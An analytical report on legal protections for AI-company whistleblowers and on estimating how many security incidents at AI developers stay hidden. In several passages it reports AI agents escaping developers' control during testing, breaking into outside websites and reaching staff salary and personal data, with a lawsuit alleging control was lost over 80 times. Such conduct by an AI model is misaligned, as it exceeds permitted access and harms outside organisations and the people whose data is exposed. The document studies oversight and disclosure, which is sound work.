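Wilson and colleagues quote answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees but give no totals. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it.

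The quotations are plausible, but several of these sources are connected. Karl Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblower protection, and he co-wrote both Wilson and colleagues' paper and the article by Sayidali and colleagues. Staff who feel safe also have less reason to contact AIWI.

AIWI has designed a better survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The survey is open only to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. To catch impostors, it asks about industry details that only insiders should know. AIWI must also persuade nervous employees that nobody can identify them. The invitation promises "no metadata collection", but its FAQ says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might deter careful employees from taking part.

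### Warnings inside OpenAI

Most people who worry about security tell their employer first, and some at OpenAI did so repeatedly. DT Next, which carried The New York Times' story, reports that the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring saw no additional security measures afterward. Staff had also asked for months about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage daily safety. The two employees said executives dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time.

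OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some AI development.

Complaints about security at OpenAI go back to before the launch of ChatGPT. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some of the staff who complained to leaders and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, even though employees often modified them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

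OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in its defences. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the executive leading a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work. This response was substantial, but it came years after the first complaints.

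Journalists are more likely to hear about warnings that a company ignored than about those it acted on, because an employee whose complaint led to a fix has little reason to call a reporter. The reports therefore can't show how often OpenAI acted on warnings, but they do show that some employees raised a problem internally more than once before anyone outside heard of it.

Employees can also face retaliation for concerns they raise only inside the company. AIWI cites research which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, since most people report internally first and would make up most of the cases anyway.

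## Whom an employee may tell, and with what protection

Employees who know of a hidden incident usually have legal protection only if they tell a manager, a regulator, the police or Congress. American law gives little protection to employees who tell a journalist or post online, even though the public learned of OpenAI's 2023 intrusion and the misuse of Mythos from journalists. Most of the laws also protect employees only if they suspect that somebody has broken the law. The table lists the main laws in force in December 2026.

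| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Workers who report to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, sometimes a reward |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
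| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees and contractors | Trade secrets, in order to report a suspected breach of the law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
| Defence contractor law | Staff of defence contractors | Contract-related wrongdoing, or a serious public danger | Managers, inspectors general, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| National Labor Relations Act | Employees who are not supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Anyone, including the press | Reinstatement, back pay |
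| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of the law | Managers, government agencies, police | Damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, breaches of SB 53 | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The same, plus court orders and legal fees |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and people who help them | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employers, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Depends on the country |

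The National Labor Relations Act is the main American exception, because it lets employees speak publicly when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions. A group of engineers could complain to a newspaper that they had to cover security alerts every weekend, and Anthropic's staff could probably complain together that Cathedral's agents had reached details of their salaries. But the theft of a model is not a working condition. The act also excludes supervisors, who often know the most about an incident, and it generally does not protect employees who reveal confidential business information.

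### Reports to the SEC

The strongest American rule against silencing employees is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It forbids anyone to hinder a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to unlisted companies too. A company can break it by putting a clause in a contract that would hinder such reports, even if the clause never silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

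OpenAI employees relied on this rule in their complaint of July 2024. Shah reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* that they alleged OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards, and that its ban on criticising the company made no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it hand over every contract with a non-disclosure clause, including those with investors. The SEC declined to comment, and in June 2025 Wilson and colleagues described the case as unresolved.

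Even a complete victory would have established only that OpenAI's staff could talk to the SEC about securities violations. These laws help only if an incident matters to investors. The complaint argued that a company misleads investors when it breaks its public promises about safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't apply to a company that made no such promises.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who go to a manager or to Congress, but it mainly covers listed companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the employee's report must concern securities or shareholder fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. Staff at Google and Meta can use the act, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic could after a stock-market listing. The Dodd-Frank Act covers unlisted companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018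 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it would not protect an engineer dismissed for warning only a manager.

### Giving trade secrets to an official

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The suspected lawbreaker need not be the employer. An employee who sues over retaliation can also use a trade secret in court papers if any document containing it is filed under seal.

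The immunity applies only to claims under trade-secret law. It does not stop the company from dismissing the employee, and the company could still argue that the employee broke a contract. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and one that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from an employee it sues for taking a trade secret.

### California's two laws

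Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a manager or a government agency. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, made many more events reportable by requiring large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee can now report a large developer for misleading statements about its framework. Employees can also report a developer that fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

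SB 53 gives more protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person.

It is unclear which employees have this extra protection. LawAI thinks a court could include anyone who works on information security, because of an odd difference between two definitions in the law. The definition that determines which employees qualify covers a theft of weights that leads to loss of property, while the one that determines what a company must report covers the same theft only if somebody dies or is injured. An engineer could therefore qualify because their job is to prevent the theft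 of weights, even though the company would have no duty to report such a theft if nobody was hurt.

Contractors have no protection under either law. Early drafts of SB 53 covered them and board members, but lawmakers narrowed the text between 2 and 5 September 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that December. SB 53 can protect employees who report a danger before it causes harm, since it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable harm, not one that has already happened. The newspaper concluded otherwise, but Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, told the newspaper he thought it covered such warnings.

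An employee who sues under SB 53 only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The California Legislature also told judges considering a temporary order against the company to weigh how its conduct affects other employees' willingness to speak. The state's penalty, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation, would not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the employee's own lawsuit could cost it far more.

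Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them each month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. LawAI warns that a company could probably work out who had used the channel, and that the law does not expressly stop it from trying. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to have trained models large enough for SB 53 to apply, OpenAI and xAI. Of the two, only OpenAI had enough revenue to be required to provide the channel.

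### When the company has broken no law

Laws that protect reports of lawbreaking may not help staff whose employer breaks no law by hiding an incident. Most states add little protection. Wilson and colleagues found that 44 states limit employers' power to dismiss people for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required the employee to identify a specific law that was broken.

Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for industries including aviation, nuclear power and mining. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with the federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the three federal laws protect employees and contractors who report a safety hazard, even if the hazard breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether any current law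 would have protected them.

The gap in whistleblower protection may be slightly smaller than claimed. The whistleblower law for defence contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one broke the law, so staff at AI developers with defence contracts might be able to use it. But a company would probably argue that the danger has to come from its work under the contract, and few engineers are likely to know the law exists.

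An employee who knows about a theft is also better placed to report it than one who knows about an escaped agent. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime even when hiding the theft is legal, so the employee can report it to the FBI as a crime. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI cited a criminal law that forbids retaliation against people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Hacking is generally a crime only if a person intended the unauthorised access, and perhaps nobody does when an agent breaks into a website. An employee who had reported the agents on the German wiki would therefore have struggled to name an offence.

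### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with five senators from both parties, would close much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of three things:

1. A breach of federal law connected with AI.
2. A company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security.
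3. A lapse in security that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The security provision fits the theft of model weights almost exactly. It would also cover warnings given before any theft, such as the memo Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board, although he would still have had to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal. The wiki incident probably falls outside all three categories, because spam on an old website is hard to describe as a substantial danger.

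Employees could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. If the company punished them, they could complain to the Labor Department, and then go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. The deadline matters because investigations can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

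The bill had not become law by early November 2026. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A 269-page House draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower provisions. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills, and Saxena reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor.

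In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

### Gaps in the bill

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps. The most important is that it helps only people who have already spoken out. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but it could still ask everyone to sign one that appears to forbid whistleblowing. The US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that such agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and make such agreements themselves illegal.

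The second gap is that the bill covers only people the company pays, so it would probably not have protected the unpaid METR and Redwood reviewers from retaliation by OpenAI. The bill also does not include outside safety organisations among those to whom an employee can report. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni both linked their dismissals from OpenAI to their contact with such organisations, and the bill would not have protected them for that contact alone.

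Their remaining concern is that the bill refers to "back pay" without mentioning equity, an ambiguity that one more sentence could resolve. An engineer who earns $280,000 in salary and $1 million in newly vested equity each year would lose $2.56 million by spending two years out of work after a dismissal. Double back pay would come to $1.12 million, less than half the loss, if a court counted only salary, and $5.12 million if it also counted equity.

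Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the Act's words about a company's failure to respond appropriately, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI closed some of the gaps that its agents had used and restarted the tests. An employee who warned a regulator that week would have had to argue that the repairs were inadequate before the attack on Hugging Face, a few days later, provided the evidence.

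Gitau and colleagues also propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation, and presuming retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of their report. They would fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes adding protection for people who report that a company ignored its own safety and security rules. That would have helped the people at OpenAI who complained about poor monitoring, if the monitoring fell short of a written rule.

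The most ambitious proposal from Gitau and colleagues is to protect employees who go public if earlier reports have failed, if they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile, or if the public faces imminent and serious danger. Such protection would be new in the United States for this kind of disclosure. Gitau and colleagues accept that it should not cover classified information.

### The objection about trade secrets

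According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later publicly supported SB 53, after lawmakers narrowed it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly. He said companies also feared that whistleblowers would drag them into disputes "in public or in private".

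This objection is weak against the federal bill. The bill protects reports to the company or the government, and existing law already lets employees give officials trade secrets in confidence to report lawbreaking. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* concluded that the bill was better for employees than SB 53 and still protected companies' legitimate interests. The objection is much stronger against protecting public disclosure, because nobody can take back a secret once it is online. A law could address this by protecting employees who reveal that an incident happened but not those who publish the stolen design or an unfixed flaw.

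### What the companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires, but so far their policies mostly follow it. OpenAI's policy does not "prohibit" staff from going to law enforcement agencies. In 2025, Wilson and colleagues found it unclear whether OpenAI was also promising not to punish staff who did so, and noted that the policy did not appear to cover reports to Congress. OpenAI has since updated the policy, after Anthropic took similar steps, and The Information suggested that this could push other developers to follow.

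In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and to provide an anonymous way to report violations of the policy. The first promise goes further than American law, but it does not release employees from their duty of confidentiality. An engineer could publicly call Anthropic's security poor and still not be free to describe a break-in. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly listed, so they must have a confidential channel for accounting complaints, but it would be of little use to an engineer worried about an escaped agent.

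When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one developer sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the developer.

### When European law protects going public

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports about AI developers in November 2025. For about eight months, people could therefore use the channel to report breaches of the AI Act, but the directive did not yet protect them for doing so.

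The directive protects more people than any of the American laws. It covers contractors, volunteers, shareholders, colleagues who help a whistleblower, and relatives whom the employer could punish at work. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which LawAI considers a weakness because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects reports of attempts to conceal a breach, and of conduct that follows the wording of EU rules but defeats their purpose.

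A person can go public and keep this protection in any of the following situations:

1. They have reported to an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases.
2. They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
3. They reasonably believe that telling an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

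The person must also have good reason to think the information is true and that revealing it is necessary to expose the breach. If so, they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, also protects some disclosures to the press, and it covers dangers to health and safety as well as lawbreaking. Neither system gives much help to someone who works for an American company in San Francisco, where most frontier researchers are.

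### An engineer who learns that weights were copied

Suppose a security engineer in California works for a large, unlisted frontier developer that SB 53 covers. The engineer discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of the company's newest model. Nobody has been hurt, and management decides to tell no one.

The law most clearly protects telling a manager, but management already knows about the theft. SB 53 would protect the engineer if a court agreed that information security staff qualify, and if the engineer reasonably believed that the stolen model posed a catastrophic danger. The second condition would be easier to meet if the company had concluded that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The anonymous channel might be more useful than telling a manager if executives had kept the theft from the board, because directors must see the reports each quarter.

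The attorney general is the best state official to tell. The engineer could report the danger, or report that the company had broken its own safety framework, which must describe how it protects unreleased weights. The engineer could also report any false public statement that the weights were safe. However, LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The state's emergency office would be less useful because the theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

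The engineer could instead tell the FBI that a thief has stolen trade secrets. Immunity for confidential disclosures would then cover any technical details, and the company would risk prosecution if it retaliated. Gitau and colleagues note that retaliation carries up to ten years in prison, but that the law does not cover reports to Congress or an attorney general. Prosecutors would decide whether to bring a case, so the engineer might still need to sue under the general California law to recover lost pay. That law does not expressly require the employer to be the lawbreaker, though the company would probably argue that it does.

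The SEC can help only if the company may have misled investors. An unlisted company can still commit fraud by selling shares while hiding something important, so the engineer's case would be strongest if the company was raising money at the time. If it had sold no shares since the theft, the SEC might have little to investigate. The engineer could report anonymously through a lawyer, and could receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if they came to more than $1 million. If the company retaliated after the report, the engineer would be entitled to double back pay.

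Employees who report to Congress may have less protection than they expect. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that this includes members of Congress. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who suspect lawbreaking and give evidence to a public body that is holding an inquiry. An engineer who answered questions from Josh Hawley's subcommittee would therefore be safer than one who called a senator's office unprompted. The defence contractor law, where it applies, explicitly covers reports to members of Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted, would remove the doubt by protecting reports of security lapses to any member.

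A journalist is the person most likely to make the theft public, but none of these American laws would protect the engineer for telling one. The company could dismiss the engineer and sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. The engineer could lower the risk by revealing only that the theft happened. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that concealed a serious danger, but the engineer would find out only after the company had sued. California law lets journalists refuse to name their sources, but the company could still search its own records for the leaker.

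A post on social media carries the same legal risks with less chance of success. The company can identify and dismiss an engineer who signs the post, and readers have little reason to believe an anonymous one. A post could also warn the thief before the police start investigating. Labour law might protect several engineers who posted together about exhausting shifts on the security team, but it would not protect an announcement that the weights had been stolen.

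An engineer in the same company's Paris office would be in a better position. If the company had signed the EU code, which covers copied weights, the engineer could reasonably believe that hiding the theft broke the AI Act and could report it to the AI Office. If the AI Office took no appropriate action within three months, the engineer could go to a newspaper and keep the directive's protection.

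## How often cyber incidents go unreported in other industries

Nobody has a full list of security incidents at AI developers, so their reporting rate (the share of incidents that reach a given audience, such as the police or the public) is unknown. Police, government statisticians, security vendors and academics have tried to measure this rate for other organisations. Their estimates range from under 10% to about 75%, mainly because they cover different incidents and audiences.

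### The victims of the Hive ransomware gang

The most reliable figure comes from a case in which investigators could see the criminals' own list of victims. In July 2022, FBI agents secretly got into the control panel of Hive, a ransomware gang that scrambled organisations' files and demanded money to restore them. Over seven months, the agents identified victims and gave them the keys to unlock their files, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. The FBI found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

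Hive had attacked about 1,500 organisations in more than 80 countries since June 2021. If the 20% reporting rate applies to all of them, about 1,200 did not report the attack.

The figure is a rounded estimate that then FBI director Christopher Wray gave at a press conference, and accounts differ on what it covers. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) took it to mean reports to law enforcement during the seven-month operation. *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push* (Kochman, 2023) described victims worldwide reporting to government authorities. The FBI may not have known of every report to a foreign police force. It also contacted many victims itself, and an organisation already talking to the FBI has less reason to file a report. Both problems would make the true rate somewhat higher than 20%.

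Ransomware victims always know about the attack, because the criminals have to announce it to get paid. The Hive figure therefore measures only how often organisations report known incidents to the authorities. It doesn't measure how many incidents go unnoticed, or how many victims told their customers or the public.

### What organisations say in surveys

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. In the previous 12 months, 43% of the businesses had noticed a breach or attack. Of those, 40% had reported their most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation, compared with 36% of the charities that had noticed one.

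Very few of these reports went to the police. Of the 204 businesses that told someone other than the firm that runs their computers, 26% told their bank or card company, 9% told Action Fraud (the national fraud reporting centre), 6% told the police and 2% told the National Crime Agency. Even if no business told more than one of the last three, only 17% of the 204 told any law enforcement body. The 204 made up at most 40% of the businesses with a breach, so no more than about 7% of businesses with a breach told law enforcement. By the same calculation, no more than 2% told their customers.

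These rates are lower than Hive's largely because the incidents were milder. The survey includes failed attacks, and most of the crimes it found were phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages. Among businesses that did not report, 72% said the incident was not significant enough to report, 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference. Claims that an incident was not significant enough are hard to check because they come from the businesses that chose not to report.

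Follow-up interviews showed that organisations often had only an informal idea of which incidents they should report. They reported mainly when they had lost personal data or a lot of money. The theft of an AI model might involve neither, at least at first.

Surveys of security staff measure concealment more directly, but security vendors run many of them. In 2023, the security software vendor Bitdefender surveyed just over 400 IT and security staff at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 42% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew it should be reported, and about 30% said they had kept one confidential. When Bitdefender asked 1,200 staff a similar question in 2025, 58% said they had been told to do this.

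Bitdefender benefits from alarming results, and the respondents may have been wrong about what their employer had to report. The percentages are also of people, not breaches, and several respondents from one company could be describing the same incident, so the figures can't be converted into a reporting rate. They do suggest that instructions to keep quiet are fairly common in large companies, which makes the Reuters accounts of what happened inside OpenAI easier to believe.

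### What changed when disclosure became compulsory

Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose material cyber incidents to investors in a public filing, under Item 1.05. They can also disclose incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01.

The law firm Debevoise counted the first year's filings in *Lessons Learned* (2025). By 21 May 2024, 17 companies had used the compulsory heading, Item 1.05, and six the voluntary one. That day, an SEC official discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material. In the rest of 2024, nine companies used the compulsory heading and 28 the voluntary one. The total stayed at roughly five filings a month, so the official's statement seems to have changed how companies labelled incidents more than how many they disclosed.

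Later counts of companies filing compulsory reports disagree. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) found 54 reports from 36 companies by 12 November 2025. ComplianceHub (2026), citing an updated Debevoise tracker, listed only 29 companies by May 2026, plus 50 that had filed voluntarily. Companies often file several reports about the same incident, and Block counted each as a separate incident, but that does not explain why Block found more companies. On either count, a few dozen companies out of several thousand disclosed a material incident in about two years.

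Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) called this far fewer than might have been expected. As a rough check, the UK survey found that 6% of large businesses had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing within a year. At that rate, about 240 of 4,000 listed American companies would be victims each year, but at most 60 filed under either heading in the first year. This suggests that a duty based on investors' interests would leave most incidents out, though the other 180 companies wouldn't necessarily have broken the rule, because a crime can be too small to matter to investors.

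The rule has worked better at getting companies to report quickly. Half of the companies in Debevoise's count filed within 4.5 business days of detecting the incident. Among the break-ins and insider cases at AI developers, the shortest wait between detection and publication was 13 days. This comparison makes the rule look a little more effective than it is, because Debevoise's count includes only companies that decided to file.

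### What companies leave out of their filings

Many companies disclose little more than that an incident occurred. Twenty of the 26 companies in Debevoise's count said that intruders had accessed or taken data, but only six described the data in their first filing, and another nine did so in an amendment. Six companies identified the suspected attacker by name or type, and none disclosed paying a ransom. BreachRx, which sells incident-response software, reviewed 71 filings from 47 companies and judged that 52% contained only vague boilerplate, according to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024).

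The SEC has pressed companies for more detail about incidents they disclosed. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances. The SEC's staff asked how many customers were affected, how long the intruders had access and what methods they used.

A filing can also mislead. On 25 January 2021, before the current rule, Flagstar Bancorp told investors that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the previous day that attackers had taken customers' names, account numbers and social security numbers. Flagstar corrected the statement two weeks later. In December 2024 it paid $3.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

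ComplianceHub reported that, as of May 2026, the SEC had not punished any company for filing late under the new rule. National Law Review (2025) noted that companies amending a filing do not say when they learned the new facts, so outsiders cannot tell whether they met the deadline. The filing requirement may not last, since the SEC has received a petition to abolish it, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025).

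Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, used a university's list of known ransomware attacks to identify 61 listed American companies that had been attacked between 2018 and 2021. They then read what those companies had written about cybersecurity in 314 annual reports. Only 75% of the companies mentioned ransomware, some of them only as something that might happen. One company described an incident or risk as material, and 31% described the damage they had suffered as immaterial.

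Investors learned very little when a company called an incident "immaterial." Among the 14 companies that put a figure on their losses, the median loss was $17.9 million for incidents they called immaterial and $44.5 million for the rest, but with so few companies, the difference could be due to chance.

The list includes only attacks that were already public, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how often companies hide attacks that nobody else knows about. But a quarter of these companies avoided the word even though their attacks were public, and companies whose attacks are still secret would probably be less forthcoming.

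### How far these rates apply to AI developers

AI developers differ from the typical victim in ways that affect each step between an incident and its disclosure. The table gives the likely effect of these differences.

| Feature of AI developers | Noticing the incident | Telling the authorities | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and specialist staff | More likely | More likely | Little effect |
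| Attention from reporters, researchers and politicians | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| State spies among the intruders | Less likely | More likely, once the company knows | Less likely |
| Valuable secrets that breach laws don't cover | Little effect | Less likely | Less likely |
| Harm done by the company's own agents | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

Organizations with more money and staff have fewer of the usual reasons for not reporting incidents. In the UK survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of those in the smallest group. A frontier developer has lawyers who know which office to contact, whereas a school attacked by Hive may not.

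Large companies also seem to lose less when they disclose an incident. Block compared share prices just before a compulsory filing with those five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.5%, while those in larger companies rose by 0.4%. This suggests disclosure has a low immediate cost for a company the size of Google, at least when it makes the announcement itself. Investors reacted much more harshly in the earlier study of attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders then exposed.

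But resources only make reporting easier. OpenAI could easily have told the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its forum, and its executives decided not to. A company with more resources can also hire lawyers to argue that it has no duty to report.

The 20% reporting rate among Hive's victims is a poor guide to how often intrusions are reported overall, because some are the work of state spies. Hive told every victim about the attack, whereas spies try to stay unnoticed. A developer can report only the intrusions it detects, so the share of all intrusions that reach the authorities must be lower than the developer's willingness to report would suggest.

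When a company does detect spying, it may well disclose it if the law requires it to. Two of the companies in Debevoise's count named Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. One was Microsoft, which disclosed in January 2024 that the group had accessed the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. The group had been inside since November, but Microsoft had detected it only a week before the disclosure. In the 2023 breach at OpenAI, the intruder also read internal messages at a large technology company. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI is not publicly traded, and the public did not learn of its breach for more than 14 months.

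Whether an incident is reported depends as much on what was lost as on who broke in. Amgen, a drug company, disclosed a breach under the SEC's compulsory heading in July 2026 after intruders reached patients' health information as well as proprietary data, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells access to SEC filings. An unlisted AI developer that lost only research notes would have had no SEC filing to make and no patients to notify. Most of the organisations in these studies lost things that a law or customer would eventually force them to discuss.

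The Hive figure and the UK survey cover organisations that suffered attacks or breaches, and none of the measurements covers an organisation that caused the harm. A developer whose agents break into another company would have to report its own conduct, so the Hive rate is probably too high for that kind of incident, except where the victim is likely to trace the attack, as Hugging Face's investigators were close to doing in July.

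20% is probably too low an estimate of how often developers tell the authorities about an ordinary break-in they have detected. Google and Anthropic went to federal officials voluntarily, and OpenAI called the FBI about the recorder in its conference room. Those are three of the six break-ins and insider cases that became public, and the 2023 intrusion is the only one of the six in which the developer is known to have decided against telling the authorities. But two of the three became public because the company's report led to a prosecution, so developers that report incidents are more likely to appear in the sample than those that don't.

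## Estimating how many incidents remain hidden

Estimating whether any serious incident remains hidden is much easier than estimating how many do. Modest assumptions about the frontier developers imply that at least one hidden incident is fairly likely. Four methods can estimate the total, but each depends on a number that outsiders can't check.

### Whether there is at least one

Suppose each developer has the same chance, q, of having a serious incident in a given year that the public does not hear about. The chance that one developer has no such incident is 1 − q. If there are n developers and their incidents are independent of one another, the chance that none of them has one is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore

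1 − (1 − q)^n

With five developers and a q of 20%, the chance that none has a hidden incident is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one is about 67%. All the values of q in this table, including the 20%, are invented. The right-hand column covers 15 developer-years and assumes that no hidden incident becomes public in the meantime.

| Chance per developer per year (q) | At least one among five developers in a year | At least one among five developers in three years |
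|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

Past incidents give a rough estimate of q. At least two serious incidents stayed hidden for more than a year: Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which began in 2022, and the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum. Two cases among five developers over the four years from 2022 to 2025, or 20 developer-years, give a q of 10% and a 41% chance of at least one such incident among the five each year. The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out incidents that are still hidden. The estimate is also imprecise, since one more case would raise q to 15%.

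The formula overstates the chance of at least one incident if developers tend to have incidents at the same time. They do to some extent, since four of them had trouble with the same testing vendor in 2026. If all five developers always had incidents together, a q of 20% would mean only a 20% chance of at least one. For that q, the chance is therefore between 20% and 67%.

The number of less serious hidden incidents can be estimated without a formula. OpenAI has told dozens of organisations about its agents' activity (over 100, according to The Standard), but the public knows the names of only a few. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its agents' behaviour. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the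 company had disclosed or outsiders had found. Inc. Russia reports a further allegation that agents reached employees' personal data at some of the notified organisations, and that most of those cases had not been public.

### Dividing known incidents by the reporting rate

If K incidents are public and they make up a share r of all incidents, the total is K ÷ r. With 10 public incidents and a share of 20%, the total is 50, of which 40 are hidden. If the share were 50%, the total would be 20, and if it were 10%, the total would be 100.

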